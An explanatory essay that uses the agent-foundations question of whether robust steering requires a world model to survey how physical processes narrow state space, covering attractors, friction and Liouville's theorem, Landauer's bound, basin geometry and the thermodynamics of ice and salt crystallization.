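# Attractors, dissipative structures and self-organization: how physical processes narrow the state space without a world model

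## The claim that steering needs a world model, and what seems to contradict it

Self-organization is a rise in order that comes from interactions among a system's own parts, with nothing outside arranging them one by one. As salt water evaporates, its ions lock into a regular lattice, and nearly any starting arrangement of the ions ends in the same kind of lattice. A thin layer of oil, heated strongly enough from below, forms a pattern of convection cells, in which warm fluid rises and cooler fluid sinks. This pattern is a dissipative structure, which lasts only while energy or matter flows through it, so the cells vanish when the heating stops. Fire narrows the range of outcomes more crudely, by reducing objects as different as a chair, a book and a log to much the same grey ash.

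All of these processes lead from many possible starting states to a few end states, and nothing in the salt water, the oil or the flame represents the surroundings. This seems to contradict an idea from agent foundations, the field that tries to define mathematically what an agent is. Some researchers there suspect that anything that reliably brings the world into a small set of states very probably contains a model of the world. Crystals, convection cells and fires look like counterexamples. Whether they are depends on how the idea is worded, and the wording has already changed once.

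### The conjecture

In 2022 Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, offered $5,000 for a precise statement and proof of the claim that steering needs a world model. He would also accept a disproof if it came with a proof of some well-motivated weaker version. His premise, taken from the agent foundations researcher John Wentworth, was that a system brings distant parts of the world into a "relatively-small chunk" of their possible states. Kwa hoped to conclude that such a system very likely contains a world model and a search process, with the probability approaching 1 as the model gets bigger or the optimization stronger.

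In the discussion under John Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), Thane Ruthenis suggested that the premise needed the word "robustly" before "steers". Wentworth replied that he had meant this all along and was so used to assuming it that he hadn't noticed the word was missing, and he edited the post. So the claim is about robust steering, which means bringing some distant part of the world into a small set of states from many starting points, even when things get in the way.

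Wentworth uses "search process" to mean something that takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves it. It need not be brute-force search, which lists the possible actions and tries each in turn, though he thinks people often read it that way. A world model is a data structure that represents the world. It takes in observations, the search process can query it, and the goal given to the search process probably points to things inside it. He is less sure about the world model's inputs and outputs than about the search process's, and he leaves the form of the queries wide open.

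He also requires each of them to be a distinct part of the system, which he defines using Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens off one region from the rest. Once you know their values, learning about the outside gives you no further information about the inside. For the search process, the blanket consists of the goal going in and the plan coming out. Stray influences may cross a blanket, as when a cosmic ray flips a bit in someone's brain, provided they carry essentially no information. He also uses nested blankets to define distance. One thing is far from another when many layers of intermediate variables lie between them, and the layers can be moments in time as well as regions of space.

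The conjecture is therefore about internal structure. For Wentworth, it isn't enough to show that a system behaves as if it had a model. He thinks the Good Regulator theorem shows only that, though people often summarize this old result from cybernetics as "every good regulator must be a model of what it regulates".

Ruthenis's argument for the conjecture is fairly intuitive. To control something far away, Ruthenis argued, a system has to manage the chain of causes leading to it and cancel the effects of the rest of the world on it, and both require prediction. Ruthenis's example was a thermostat that holds a room at one temperature while a hostile civilization tries to cool it. Ruthenis conceded, though, that simple rules of thumb might work well for a system cut off from most outside influence. That concession matters here because a crystal growing in an undisturbed beaker faces little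 outside interference.

The researcher Alex Flint doubted the structural half of the claim. Flint started with an agent that builds a world model and then searches for a plan, both by gradient descent, which takes many small steps that each improve a score. Flint then sketched a second program to match it. This one starts from a rough plan and repeatedly samples a batch of candidate world models, scores each one with the first agent's modelling objective, and adjusts the plan slightly for each candidate in proportion to its score. It should eventually reach the same plan, though with more computation, without ever storing a single best world model. If that is right, a system can plan well without the separate parts that Wentworth is looking for. Flint thought the useful thing to prove would be that the most efficient version of such a program must keep modelling and planning apart.

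Nobody has proved the conjecture, and strictly speaking it isn't one yet. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Alex Altair (2024) pointed out that a conjecture needs a mathematical statement that could be true or false, and he and his colleagues were still defining the objects the idea is about. He would find a disproof as exciting as a proof. He also gave an example of how a simple system can look clever. In mazes without loops, following the left wall always leads to the exit and requires no map. The rule looks impressive only because all the mazes are of a kind that suits it. Something similar may be true of crystals.

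*Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, a later paper, gives an idea of how far the proofs have got. It concerns policies (rules for choosing actions) that run on finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states. If a policy's successes increase faster, as the environment grows, than those of any policy that always does the same thing, then the policy cannot be a lookup table and its automaton must contain at least two separate loops. The proof infers structure from behaviour alone, as researchers in the field want to do, but having two loops falls far short of having a world model.

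### Counting states in bits

Information theory provides a common measure of narrowing, which is needed to compare a crystal with a planner. A system's state space is the set of all states it could be in, at a stated level of description. The level matters a great deal. A microstate is the exact state of every particle, while a macrostate is a coarse description, such as "a cup of tea at 60 degrees", that fits an enormous number of microstates.

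Entropy measures how spread out a system is over its state space. If the states have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

which comes to log₂ N when there are N equally likely states. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Put a marble in a box with 16 slots, each equally likely, and the entropy of its position is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Now tip the box on its side and shake it, so that the marble ends up in one of the 4 slots along the bottom, again with equal chances. The entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The marble's position has lost 2 bits, and that loss is what "narrowing" means from here on.

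Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. For a state X and an action or reading A it is

I(X; A) = H(X) − H(X|A)

the uncertainty about X minus the uncertainty that remains once A is known. Suppose the 16 slots form four rows of four, and a camera reports the row in which the marble starts. Before the report there are 4 bits of uncertainty about the starting slot, and after it there are 2, so the report carries 2 bits of mutual information with the marble's position. A world model in Wentworth's sense would need a good deal more than this, but it could hardly do with less: a part of a system that has no mutual information with the surroundings cannot represent how they happen to be.

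However, shaking the box requires no camera. A person can do it with their eyes closed, and gravity still removes the 2 bits. Narrowing alone therefore doesn't imply a model, and any version of the conjecture that rests only on narrowing is wrong.

### Attractors and optimizing systems

In the mathematics of dynamical systems, which deals with anything whose state changes over time by a fixed rule, narrowing ends at an attractor. An attractor is a set of states that a system approaches from a range of starting states, called the basin of attraction, and returns to after small disturbances. For a ball in a valley with some friction, the attractor is the ball at rest at the bottom, and the basin is everywhere inside the rim.

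Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020), published two years before his exchange with Wentworth, bases its definition of optimization on the same idea. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any configuration in a broad basin toward a much smaller set of target configurations, and keeps tending toward that set when disturbed on the way. One of its examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. If someone overwrites the current estimate with another number while the program runs, the next steps pull the estimate back, and the program eventually prints the same answer. Another example is a building site, where if someone knocks down some walls at night, the builders will put them up again in the morning.

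Many systems fail the test. If one ball on a busy billiard table is moved, all the balls are likely to come to rest somewhere else. A satellite that is nudged follows a new orbit, with no tendency to return to the old one. A capped bottle keeps its water in, but the water started inside, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. Similarly, the universe as a whole drifts toward maximum entropy, but states at or near maximum entropy already make up almost all the states there are, so Flint excludes it or at best counts it as an extremely weak case.

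Flint said that his optimizing systems are what dynamical systems theory calls systems with one or more attractors. So the definition does not separate minds from other physical processes, and he did not intend it to. The ball in the valley qualifies, and a cooling solution seems to qualify about as easily, since stirring the ions does not stop the lattice from forming later.

Flint's definition, unlike Wentworth's premise, treats the thing that optimizes and the thing being optimized as one system. Flint argues that the two often can't be separated. A tree, for example, grows toward its full size and recovers from the loss of a branch, but it can't be divided into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. Wentworth's premise needs that division, because a system that steers "far-away parts of the world" has to be something other than those parts. A crystal can therefore be an optimizing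 system in Flint's sense without steering anything in Wentworth's, if one can't say where the steering system ends and the steered world begins.

One reviewer of Flint's essay thought it left out learning, which the reviewer considered essential to agents. In this reviewer's view, an agent can steer any of a whole class of universes without knowing in advance which one it is in, and to do that it has to learn. Without the learning requirement, the definition also covers bacteria "optimizing" for infection and a warming climate "optimizing" for heat. The objection is fair if the aim is to define agents. But the breadth of Flint's definition is useful for judging the conjecture, because it groups together systems that robustly narrow the state space, with or without a model.

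### What a counterexample would prove

Flint asked Wentworth whether someone could disprove the claim by producing one system that steers far-away parts of the world into a small part of their state space with no internal world model or planning. Wentworth answered that this could be enough in principle, but that he would not be surprised to look at such a system and conclude that the problem description had left something out. For instance, the counterexample might work only under very special conditions, in which case one could dismiss it as unlikely to arise spontaneously in a large system. He said a real disproof should include an argument that nothing basically like the claim is true.

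A claim that gains a new condition whenever someone finds a counterexample risks becoming empty, unless each condition is natural in its own right and does more than remove one awkward case. The discussion under Wentworth's post illustrates this. A commenter, Shmi, offered a black hole, which pulls distant matter into a small region and, as far as anyone knows, contains no plans. Flint offered a nuclear bomb, a virus that makes a whole population cough, and a computer script that waits a day and then takes over other machines through a security flaw. Adam Jermyn replied that the bomb succeeds by brute force and does the same thing wherever it is, so perhaps the actions should have to be specific to the starting situation. He thought the virus and the script are not robust, because immune systems adapt and people patch software. Eigil Rischel added that hardly any initial state of a computer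 includes such a script, unless the programmer counts as part of the system, and the programmer does have a world model. Flint was not persuaded by this last point, because hardly any arrangement of carbon, oxygen, hydrogen and nitrogen atoms includes a programmer either.

Crystals can't be dismissed as rare, because salt crystallizes whenever its water evaporates. This happens without an engineer, and lightning starts fires without one too. These are also physical systems, so they can't be dismissed as a quirk of the mathematics, and Wentworth granted that a physical counterexample would at least have that advantage. For the conjecture to survive, some other condition has to exclude them.

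One theorem suggests where to look for it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered an agent that receives a goal and then acts in a finite environment whose state it can fully see. A goal may be a chain of up to n sub-goals, to reach in order. They assumed that, for every such goal, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. From the agent's choices alone one can then estimate P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error no larger than

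√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition that happens half the time and an agent that performs optimally on chains of 51 sub-goals, this comes to 0.1. The method is to offer the agent either-or goals and see which branch it chooses, because its choice reveals which is more likely to succeed. The paper also proves that if an agent is competent only at goals that its next action must achieve, its choices provide no information about these probabilities, even when it is optimal.

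The theorem falls short of what Wentworth asked for in two ways. It locates the information in the agent's policy rather than in a separate part of the agent, and it assumes an environment with no hidden state, which he had ruled out in advance. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes the second limitation but not the first. It also covers agents that act partly at random, though the estimate recovered from them is poorer. *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) measures how much information about the world an optimal policy must contain, but explicitly makes no claim about the form an internal model takes.

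The theorem does not apply to crystals because it assumes an agent that does well at a great many goals, which someone else gives it. Nobody can give salt water a goal, and it can form only one lattice. Kwa's premise has no such condition, although Wentworth's account of search comes close to requiring this, since a search process must accept goals from a fairly broad range.

We can therefore test a physical process against the conjecture on four points: narrowing, robustness, distance and the source of the target. A salt crystal clearly narrows the state space as it grows. That leaves open how much disturbance its growth can absorb, how far its influence reaches beyond itself, and whether physics fixed its lattice or something chose it. If the crystal falls short on robustness or distance, it is not a counterexample to the conjecture as worded. If it falls short only because nothing chose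 its target, the conjecture needs another condition to exclude it.

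## How an attractor turns many starting states into few

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics and later co-wrote the good regulator theorem, argued from two premises in *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962): systems in general go to equilibrium, and most of a system's states are not equilibria. A system on its way to equilibrium therefore passes from a larger number of states to a smaller number. This is a form of selection, because the system leaves some states and stays in another. Ashby concluded that "every machine, as it goes to equilibrium, performs the corresponding act of selection" (quoted in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization*), contrary to the often repeated claim that a machine cannot select.

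Suppose a machine has eight states and a fixed rule for moving between them. States 1 to 5 all eventually lead to state 6, which leads only to itself. State 7 leads to state 8, which also leads only to itself. If all eight starting states are equally likely, the initial uncertainty is 3 bits. At the end, the machine is in state 6 with probability 3/4 and in state 8 with probability 1/4, which leaves 0.81 bits, so the rule has removed about 2.2 bits of uncertainty.

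Ashby measured organization by redundancy, a quantity from Claude Shannon's information theory:

R = 1 − H/Hmax

where H is the entropy and Hmax is the largest entropy the system could have. R is 0 when every state is equally likely and 1 when only one state is possible. In the example it rises from 0 to 0.73. Ashby held that only a fall in H should count as self-organization, because Hmax can rise only if someone redefines the system by changing its number of states. Heinz von Foerster (2003), in an essay that dates from 1960, used the same measure but allowed for growth. A system that takes in new parts raises its Hmax, so its redundancy goes up if H stays constant meanwhile. He admitted that this seems to make a self-organizing system out of a bucket while someone pours sand into it. His answer was that H does not stay constant there, unless each new grain goes in with exactly the same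 order as the grains before it.

Redundancy measures only how tightly a system's state is confined. By that standard, an organism that dies and fossilizes has organized itself into a piece of rock, as *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014) points out. *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* (2019) summarizes a different measure, which the statistician Cosma Shalizi proposed in 2001. He defined self-organization as a rise in statistical complexity, the least information needed to specify the state of a system's causal architecture. A system stuck in one state has a redundancy of 1 and a statistical complexity of 0. Shalizi's measure is probably closer to what people admire in living things, but redundancy is the right measure for the conjecture about steering because that conjecture concerns small sets of final states.

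### Why a frictionless system never settles

A fixed law of motion doesn't guarantee narrowing. Ashby's argument relies on the premise that systems in general go to equilibrium, which isn't true of every machine. If we change the eight-state machine so that each state leads to the next and state 8 leads back to state 1, the rule is still fixed, but the machine never settles. Someone who didn't know its starting state would know no more about its current state after a million steps, because no two states lead to the same successor.

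Shalizi makes the corresponding objection about physics in his notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*. He thinks Ashby was on to something but overstated it. The counterexamples are chaotic Hamiltonian systems. A Hamiltonian system is a mechanical system without friction, whose motion follows entirely from a formula for its energy. Its state space is called phase space, and each point in it gives the position and momentum of every particle. A chaotic Hamiltonian system can wander over essentially all of its phase space and never come to rest. Shalizi would replace "equilibrium" with "attractor" and then work out where Ashby's results fail.

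The replacement helps with systems that settle into a repeating motion and so never reach equilibrium in Ashby's sense. It does not help with Hamiltonian systems, which have no attractors, as *Reexamining a Geometric Theory of Biological Growth* (2021) notes. This follows from Liouville's theorem, which says that frictionless motion preserves volume in phase space.

The theorem is easy to check for a mass m on a spring of stiffness κ. Write q for the position and p for the momentum, with a dot for the rate of change. Without friction,

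q̇ = p/m  and  ṗ = −κq

Each point in a small patch of starting states in the plane of q and p moves according to these equations. The patch's area grows at a fractional rate equal to how steeply q̇ rises with q plus how steeply ṗ rises with p. Both terms are zero here because q̇ depends only on p and ṗ depends only on q, so the area never changes. The two terms also add up to zero for every pair of position and momentum in any Hamiltonian system, however many particles it has.

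The patch can still change shape. In a chaotic system it stretches into a long thread and folds over and over until it passes close to every point the system can reach. Its volume stays the same, and so does the Gibbs entropy, which is computed over exact states. *Microscopic chaos and transport in thermostated dynamical systems* derives that the production of this entropy is strictly zero if the dynamics preserve volume. An attractor much smaller than its basin would need the volume to shrink, which the theorem rules out. Henri Poincaré proved a result that counts even more strongly against Ashby's premise. If such a system has only a finite volume of phase space to move in, almost every starting state comes back arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often.

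Ashby stated his principle for "isolated" systems, but a system can narrow its own range of states only if it is open, so that the differences among its starting states can pass into its surroundings. This usually happens through friction. When air slows a swinging weight, the weight's energy and the traces of how it was swinging pass into the motion of air molecules. Liouville's theorem still holds for the weight and the air taken together, so the differences survive as slightly different motions of an enormous number of molecules, from which nobody could recover them.

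Von Foerster reached a similar conclusion by considering where to draw a system's boundary. If a closed, insulated boundary surrounds a supposedly self-organizing system and anything irreversible happens inside, the entropy inside must rise. One could draw a tighter boundary around the region where entropy did fall, but the same argument applies there too, and so on until no system is left. He kept the term "self-organizing system" for systems in constant contact with an environment that supplies energy and order. A freezing liquid meets this condition by giving off heat.

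### The damped oscillator, bit by bit

Adding friction to the mass on the spring changes one term:

q̇ = p/m  and  ṗ = −κq − γp

Here γ is the rate at which friction removes momentum. The momentum equation now does depend on p, with slope −γ, and the two terms that used to cancel add up to −γ. A patch of area A(0) therefore shrinks as

A(t) = A(0) exp(−γt)

If the starting states are spread evenly over the patch, their entropy is the base-2 logarithm of its area, plus a constant that depends on the units. So the entropy falls by γ/ln 2 bits per second. This rate doesn't depend on the stiffness of the spring or where the mass started. Sahbani, Das and Green (2025), in *Phase space contraction rate for classical mixed states*, give the same contraction rate for the damped oscillator, which they write as −γ/m because their γ is not divided by the mass. They also give the general rule behind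 the conversion to bits, which is that the rate of change of the Gibbs entropy equals the contraction rate averaged over all the states the system might be in.

*Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (Barros, Whitelam and colleagues, 2026) uses a microscopic cantilever, a beam fixed at one end, that vibrates in air 1,090 times a second. Its quality factor, which is high when friction is weak, is about 7. These two figures give a γ of about 980 per second, so by the formula friction removes about 1,400 bits per second, or 1.3 bits per vibration.

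Friction can't narrow the range of states forever. The air molecules that slow the cantilever also strike it at random, and at room temperature this makes its tip jitter by about 1 nanometre. Suppose its position is initially uncertain by 1,000 nanometres, with an equivalent uncertainty in momentum. Each uncertainty can shrink by a factor of 1,000 before it reaches the level of the jitter, so the area can shrink by a factor of a million, a loss of about 20 bits. About 19 of those bits are gone after 14 milliseconds, or some 15 vibrations. The last bit takes longer because thermal noise adds uncertainty almost as fast as friction removes it. The narrowing stops once the two rates match, although friction acts just as before.

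Without the noise, the equations would shrink the area toward zero and remove an unlimited number of bits, which no physical system could do. Collisions with the air cause both the friction and the noise, so they make narrowing possible but also limit how far it goes.

### What a lost bit costs

The entropy that leaves the oscillator has to arrive somewhere. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least heat that this takes. To erase one bit of memory, which means bringing it to a standard state whichever of its two states it started in, one must release at least

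kT ln 2

of heat into the surroundings, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 K, a warm room, that is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Erasing a bit is narrowing in its simplest form, two starting states and one final state, and the second law of thermodynamics imposes the same minimum on any process that removes a bit of entropy from a system into surroundings at temperature T.

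The damped cantilever dissipates some 70,000 times as much heat as the narrowing requires. Losing 20 bits requires dissipating only about 14 kT, but a cantilever whose position is uncertain by 1,000 times the thermal jitter has, on average, a million times the thermal energy, and it loses nearly all of that as heat.

Careful experiments come much closer to Landauer's bound. According to Barros and colleagues, the bound was first verified in 2012, using a microscopic particle that optical tweezers held in a double well, which is two valleys with a barrier between them. The particle represents 0 in the left valley and 1 in the right. Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto describe an experiment of this kind in *Information and thermodynamics* (2015). As they slowed the erasure, the average heat fell and levelled off at the bound. A 2021 paper, also titled *Information and thermodynamics*, reports an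 experiment with a cantilever that came within 1% of the bound in as little as 100 milliseconds.

In the basic erasure procedure that Barros and colleagues describe, the two valleys first merge into one, and the cantilever jumps back and forth until its position no longer depends on where it began. The valleys then separate again, with a tilt and a high barrier that keep the cantilever on the chosen side. Finally, the experimenters restore the original landscape. They fix this schedule in advance and use the same one whether the memory held 0 or 1, so erasing the bit doesn't require knowing its value. A feedback circuit does compare the cantilever's position with a threshold, but only to imitate the two valleys. The particle in optical tweezers is a cleaner case because light forms its valleys directly.

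Haste raises the price. For slow erasures with the basic procedure, Barros and colleagues found an average cost of about

kT (ln 2 + 4.2/τ)

where τ is the duration in vibrations. An erasure that takes ten vibrations costs 1.1 kT, against a minimum of 0.69 kT. The formula fails once the erasure is faster than the cantilever's relaxation time of about two vibrations, because the cantilever then heats up faster than the air can cool it. The basic procedure soon leaves the memory in the wrong state more than one time in ten. Barros and colleagues used a learning algorithm to find better schedules, which failed between one time in a thousand and one in a hundred at speeds where the basic one was useless. An erasure lasting a single vibration also took a quarter of the work. Still, a fast enough erasure has no time to shed heat as it goes, and in that limit, with very weak friction, the minimum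 average work is nearer kT than kT ln 2.

### What each kind of attractor leaves undetermined

The damped oscillator's attractor is a fixed point, a single state in which the system stays. Once we know that the system has settled, we know its state, apart from thermal jitter. A system at a fixed point can still be active. *About the oscillatory possibilities of the dynamical systems* (2009) gives the example of a rod with one end hotter than the other, which settles into a steady temperature gradient while heat keeps flowing through it.

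A limit cycle is a closed loop of states that a system goes round repeatedly. In a pendulum clock, friction takes energy from the pendulum on every swing and the clockwork puts it back, so weak and strong initial pushes lead to the same width of swing. The cycle does not determine the phase, which is how far round the loop the pendulum is at a given moment. If someone jogs the clock, the width of the swing recovers, but the clock stays slightly ahead or behind. Specifying the phase to a hundredth of a cycle still takes 6.6 bits of information.

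Strange attractors leave more states possible. The motion on them is chaotic, so two almost identical states separate exponentially fast, yet the volume of any patch of states keeps shrinking. Both can happen because a patch can stretch in one direction while it shrinks faster in another. Suppose that every second a patch doubles in length and shrinks to an eighth of its width. Its area falls to a quarter each second, a loss of 2 bits, while a difference along its length grows about a thousandfold in ten seconds. The patch has to fold to stay within bounds, and endless stretching and folding produces a fractal, a set with fine detail at every scale. *The Equivalence of Dissipation from Gibbs' Entropy Production with Phase-Volume Loss* (2015) analyses an oscillator in contact with heat reservoirs. In that model, the oscillator's fractal attractor has zero phase-space volume, and the volume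 lost over time matches the heat that goes to the reservoirs divided by their temperature.

Narrowing a system's range of states doesn't necessarily make it predictable. A system on a strange attractor is confined to far fewer states than it could have started in, but nobody can predict for long where on the attractor it will be. Similarly, weather forecasters can rule out snow in the Sahara in July more confidently than they can predict next month's rain.

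### Several basins, and how tangled they get

Many systems have more than one attractor. The double well has two, one in each valley, and it can store a bit because where the particle ends up depends on where it started. In the eight-state machine, the 0.81 bits that remain at the end are information about the starting state. A system with many attractors narrows the state space less than a system with one, and the information it retains about its starting state is its memory.

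Basins can have intricate shapes, even in systems with few variables, rather than forming compact regions around their attractors. *The size of the sync basin resolved* (Groisman, De Vita and colleagues, 2025) mentions basins with fractal boundaries, Wada basins and riddled basins. Every boundary point of a Wada basin touches at least three basins, and every point of a riddled basin has points of another basin arbitrarily close to it.

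The picture of the lake fails for a simpler reason when there are many variables. In *Basins with Tentacles*, Zhang and Strogatz (2021) studied a ring of 83 identical oscillators, each adjusting its phase toward those of its two neighbours. The ring can settle with all phases equal or with the phases making q full twists around the ring. Twisted states are stable when the number of twists, in either direction, is less than a quarter of the number of oscillators, so this ring has 41 attractors, including the one with equal phases.

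Earlier researchers had disagreed about how big the basins are. One group started the ring from random states, counted how often it ended in each twisted state, and found that basin size falls off with q as a bell curve. Another group doubted this method because random samples can't cover such a large space. With 80 oscillators, even ten points in each direction would mean 10⁸⁰ samples. This second group instead measured how far the ring can be pushed from each twisted state before it leaves the basin, treated the basin as a cube of about that size, and found an exponential decline.

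Zhang and Strogatz showed that random sampling was sound, because its error depends on how often an outcome occurs and not on the number of dimensions. A million samples are enough to measure a basin that fills one part in 3,000 of the space to within about 5%. The mistake was using the cubes, which together cover at most 10⁻³⁴ of the state space. Most of a basin lies about as far from its attractor as a random state would, in long thin extensions that wind among those of other basins. Zhang and Strogatz compare such a basin to an octopus with nearly all of its volume in the tentacles. A straight line drawn outward from an attractor leaves its basin, re-enters it further out, and leaves it again.

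They think this shape is common, based on a counting argument. If every basin fitted in a box half as wide as the state space, it would take at least 2⁸³ basins, or about 10²⁵, to fill the 83-dimensional space. The ring has only 41, so its basins must spread much further than such a box. The argument applies to any system whose number of attractors grows more slowly than exponentially with its size.

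*The tentacles landscape* (Groisman, 2026) proves the whole picture for a closely related ring, in which a slightly different coupling fixes the number of twists from the start. The proof is useful because standard numerical methods can be unreliable. Groisman notes that in another supposed example, packings of soft spheres, later work found that these methods had assigned many starting states to the wrong basins. The proof also lets us calculate how much the uncertainty shrinks. For 83 oscillators, with each phase recorded to a tenth of a cycle, a random start carries about 276 bits of uncertainty. At the end, only the number of twists and the phase common to all the oscillators remain uncertain, which amounts to less than 7 bits by Groisman's formula for the basin sizes.

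Not every basin has tentacles. *Rare but stable* (2026) describes a model of swarmalators, which are oscillators that also move around, with a rarely reached state whose basin is only a compact core. The paper attributes the difference to the range of the interactions. In the ring, each oscillator responds only to its neighbours, so a distant state can evolve toward an attractor through a series of local rearrangements. In the swarmalator model, each unit responds to the average of all the others, which prevents this.

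The shape of a basin affects how robust the outcome is. Near an attractor, the ring returns to it after any sufficiently small push. *Rare but stable* found that far out in a tentacle, a small push sends about half of the states to a different number of twists. Such a push often changes which twisted state the ring reaches, but the ring still ends in one of the few, so the state space still narrows.

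None of these cases required a representation of anything. Contraction required friction, or some other contact that lets entropy out, and surroundings that could absorb it. Friction is the most likely place to find a hidden model, because its force depends on the momentum at each instant and so carries information about it. But nothing in the oscillator stores that information or uses it to select among forces. The force is proportional to the momentum wherever the mass is, and it would be the same if the spring's resting point were elsewhere.

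## Crystallization: order reached by giving off heat

Friction lets a swinging weight pass its entropy to the air. A freezing liquid gets rid of entropy too, by releasing heat as its molecules bond to one another, and the order that results is visible. Whether a liquid freezes depends on its free energy,

G = H − TS

where H is the enthalpy (roughly, the energy of the molecules and the bonds between them), T is the absolute temperature and S is the entropy. At constant temperature and pressure, a change can happen by itself only if it lowers G. Ice has the lower H because its molecules bond more completely. Liquid water has the higher S because its molecules can arrange themselves in more ways, and this advantage counts for more the higher the temperature. The two balance at 0 °C, and below that ice has the lower free energy.

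This is the second law of thermodynamics in a convenient form. The heat that leaves the water raises the entropy of the surroundings by that heat divided by T, so a fall in G equals T times the rise in the total entropy of the water and its surroundings.

### The entropy budget of freezing water

Melting a mole of ice at 0 °C takes 6,010 joules, according to LibreTexts' *Phase Changes the Fusion of Ice*, so freezing a mole of water releases the same amount. Dividing this by 273.15 K gives the entropy the water loses, 22.00 J/(mol K). One bit per molecule is 5.76 J/(mol K), so the water loses 3.8 bits per molecule. If the surroundings are also at 0 °C, they gain exactly as much entropy as the water loses. The total doesn't change, which is why ice and water can coexist at that temperature.

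At −10 °C the sums no longer balance. Liquid water has a heat capacity of about 75.3 J/(mol K) and ice about 37.7, so cooling takes more heat and more entropy out of the liquid than out of the ice, and the gap between them shrinks. With a difference of 37.6 in heat capacity, the figures per mole are:

- heat released: 6,010 − 37.6 × 10 = 5,634 J
- entropy lost by the water: 22.00 − 37.6 × ln(273.15/263.15) = 20.60 J/K
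- entropy gained by the surroundings: 5,634/263.15 = 21.41 J/K
- change in total entropy: 21.41 − 20.60 = +0.81 J/K

*Second Law Questions and Worked Answers* (2025) does a similar calculation for −29 °C but leaves out the heat capacities. It finds a loss of 21.9 J/K and a gain of 24.4 J/K, for a net gain of 2.5 J/K. Including the heat capacities reduces both the loss and the gain by about 4 J/K, so the net gain is still about 2.4 J/K.

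Freezing narrows a state space while releasing little more heat than the minimum required. At −10 °C the water loses 20.60 J/K of entropy, so by Landauer's bound it must release at least 5,421 joules. It releases 5,634, only 4% more, whereas the damped cantilever dissipated some 70,000 times its minimum. Closer to 0 °C, both the excess and the fall in free energy that drives the freezing are smaller.

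The loss is also only partial. Ice at 0 °C still has an entropy of about 41 J/(mol K), or 7 bits per molecule, mostly because its molecules still vibrate. They have lost most of their freedom to move around and rotate.

### Why a cold liquid can stay liquid

Water below 0 °C doesn't have to freeze at once. A small crystal has a large surface for its volume, and molecules at the surface bond less well than those inside. For a spherical crystal of radius r, the change in free energy is

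ΔG = 4πr²γ − (4/3)πr³ρ|Δμ|

where γ is the free energy per unit area of the surface between ice and water, ρ is the number of molecules per unit volume of ice, and |Δμ| is the free energy that each molecule loses on freezing. The surface cost grows as r² and the gain from the bulk as r³, so ΔG first rises and then falls. Setting its slope to zero puts the peak at

r* = 2γ/(ρ|Δμ|)

A crystal of this size is the critical nucleus. Smaller ones tend to melt and larger ones tend to grow.

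In *Homogeneous ice nucleation at moderate supercooling from molecular simulation* (2013), Sanz, Vega and colleagues estimated the size of the critical ice nucleus, which no one had yet observed in an experiment. They placed a ball of ice in simulated cold water, with up to about 180,000 molecules in all, and looked for the temperature at which the ball neither grew nor melted. In one of their two models of water, the critical nucleus at 14.5 degrees below the melting point has about 7,900 molecules and a radius of 4 nanometres, and the barrier (the height of the peak in ΔG) is 487 kT. At 34.5 degrees below, the nucleus has only 600 molecules and the barrier falls to 85 kT. These barriers could change by up to 20% depending on which surface molecules are counted as ice.

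The cold liquid is also an attractor. Small crystals form in it by chance and melt again, so the liquid recovers from small disturbances. The critical nucleus is on the boundary between the liquid's basin and the crystal's. When Sanz and colleagues started 30 runs from a nucleus of critical size, it grew in about half of them and melted in the rest.

The chance of crossing the barrier falls exponentially with its height. At a barrier of about 250 kT, one critical nucleus would exist, on average, in a volume 10⁶⁰ times that of all the water on Earth. Sanz and colleagues concluded that water less than 20 degrees below its melting point cannot freeze unless something other than water starts it off. Usually an impurity or the wall of the container provides a surface on which ice forms more easily. Without such help, pure water in practice freezes about 37 degrees below its melting point. Experiments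 and the simulations in *Homogeneous ice nucleation evaluated for several water models* (2014) agree on this figure.

The same theory covers salt crystallizing from water. *Solid–Liquid Interfacial Free Energy from Computer Simulations* gives |Δμ| in this case as kT ln ζ, where ζ is roughly the solution's concentration divided by that of a saturated solution. Evaporation raises ζ, which shrinks the critical nucleus much as cooling does for ice.

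### How a growing crystal corrects mistakes

Molecules reach the surface of a crystal at random, and many attach in the wrong place or at the wrong angle. The lattice still comes out regular because a misplaced molecule usually has weaker bonds, so it soon shakes loose and can attach again elsewhere. Whitelam and Jack (2014), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Dynamic Pathways to Self-assembly*, describe this reversibility as a crucial method of error correction. The bonds must be strong enough to hold the finished structure together but weak enough for heat to break the wrong ones.

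*Analyzing mechanisms and microscopic reversibility of self-assembly* (Grant, Jack and Whitelam, 2011) illustrates the compromise with a simple model. A particle can be free, bound in the one correct way, or bound in one of several wrong ways, and wrong bonds are half as strong as the correct one. Suppose there are nine wrong ways. If the bonds are so strong that particles stay where they first land, only one in ten lands correctly. Weaker bonds let a particle try again, and it needs about ten attempts on average to bind correctly. With a correct bond of 10 kT, at the concentration used in the paper, 94% of the particles are eventually bound correctly. Doubling the bond strength raises that to almost 100% but makes the wait about 150 times as long, so an experiment of fixed length may end with a worse crystal.

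In more detailed simulations of proteins that form flat sheets, a particle typically binds and unbinds hundreds or thousands of times before it reaches its final position. The range of bond strengths that lets a crystal grow with few errors can be narrow. *A minimal scenario for the origin of non-equilibrium order* (2024) describes a model in which crystals begin to grow at a bond strength of about 8.7 in the model's units. Raising the strength from 9.5 to 10 speeds up growth but leaves errors in most rows.

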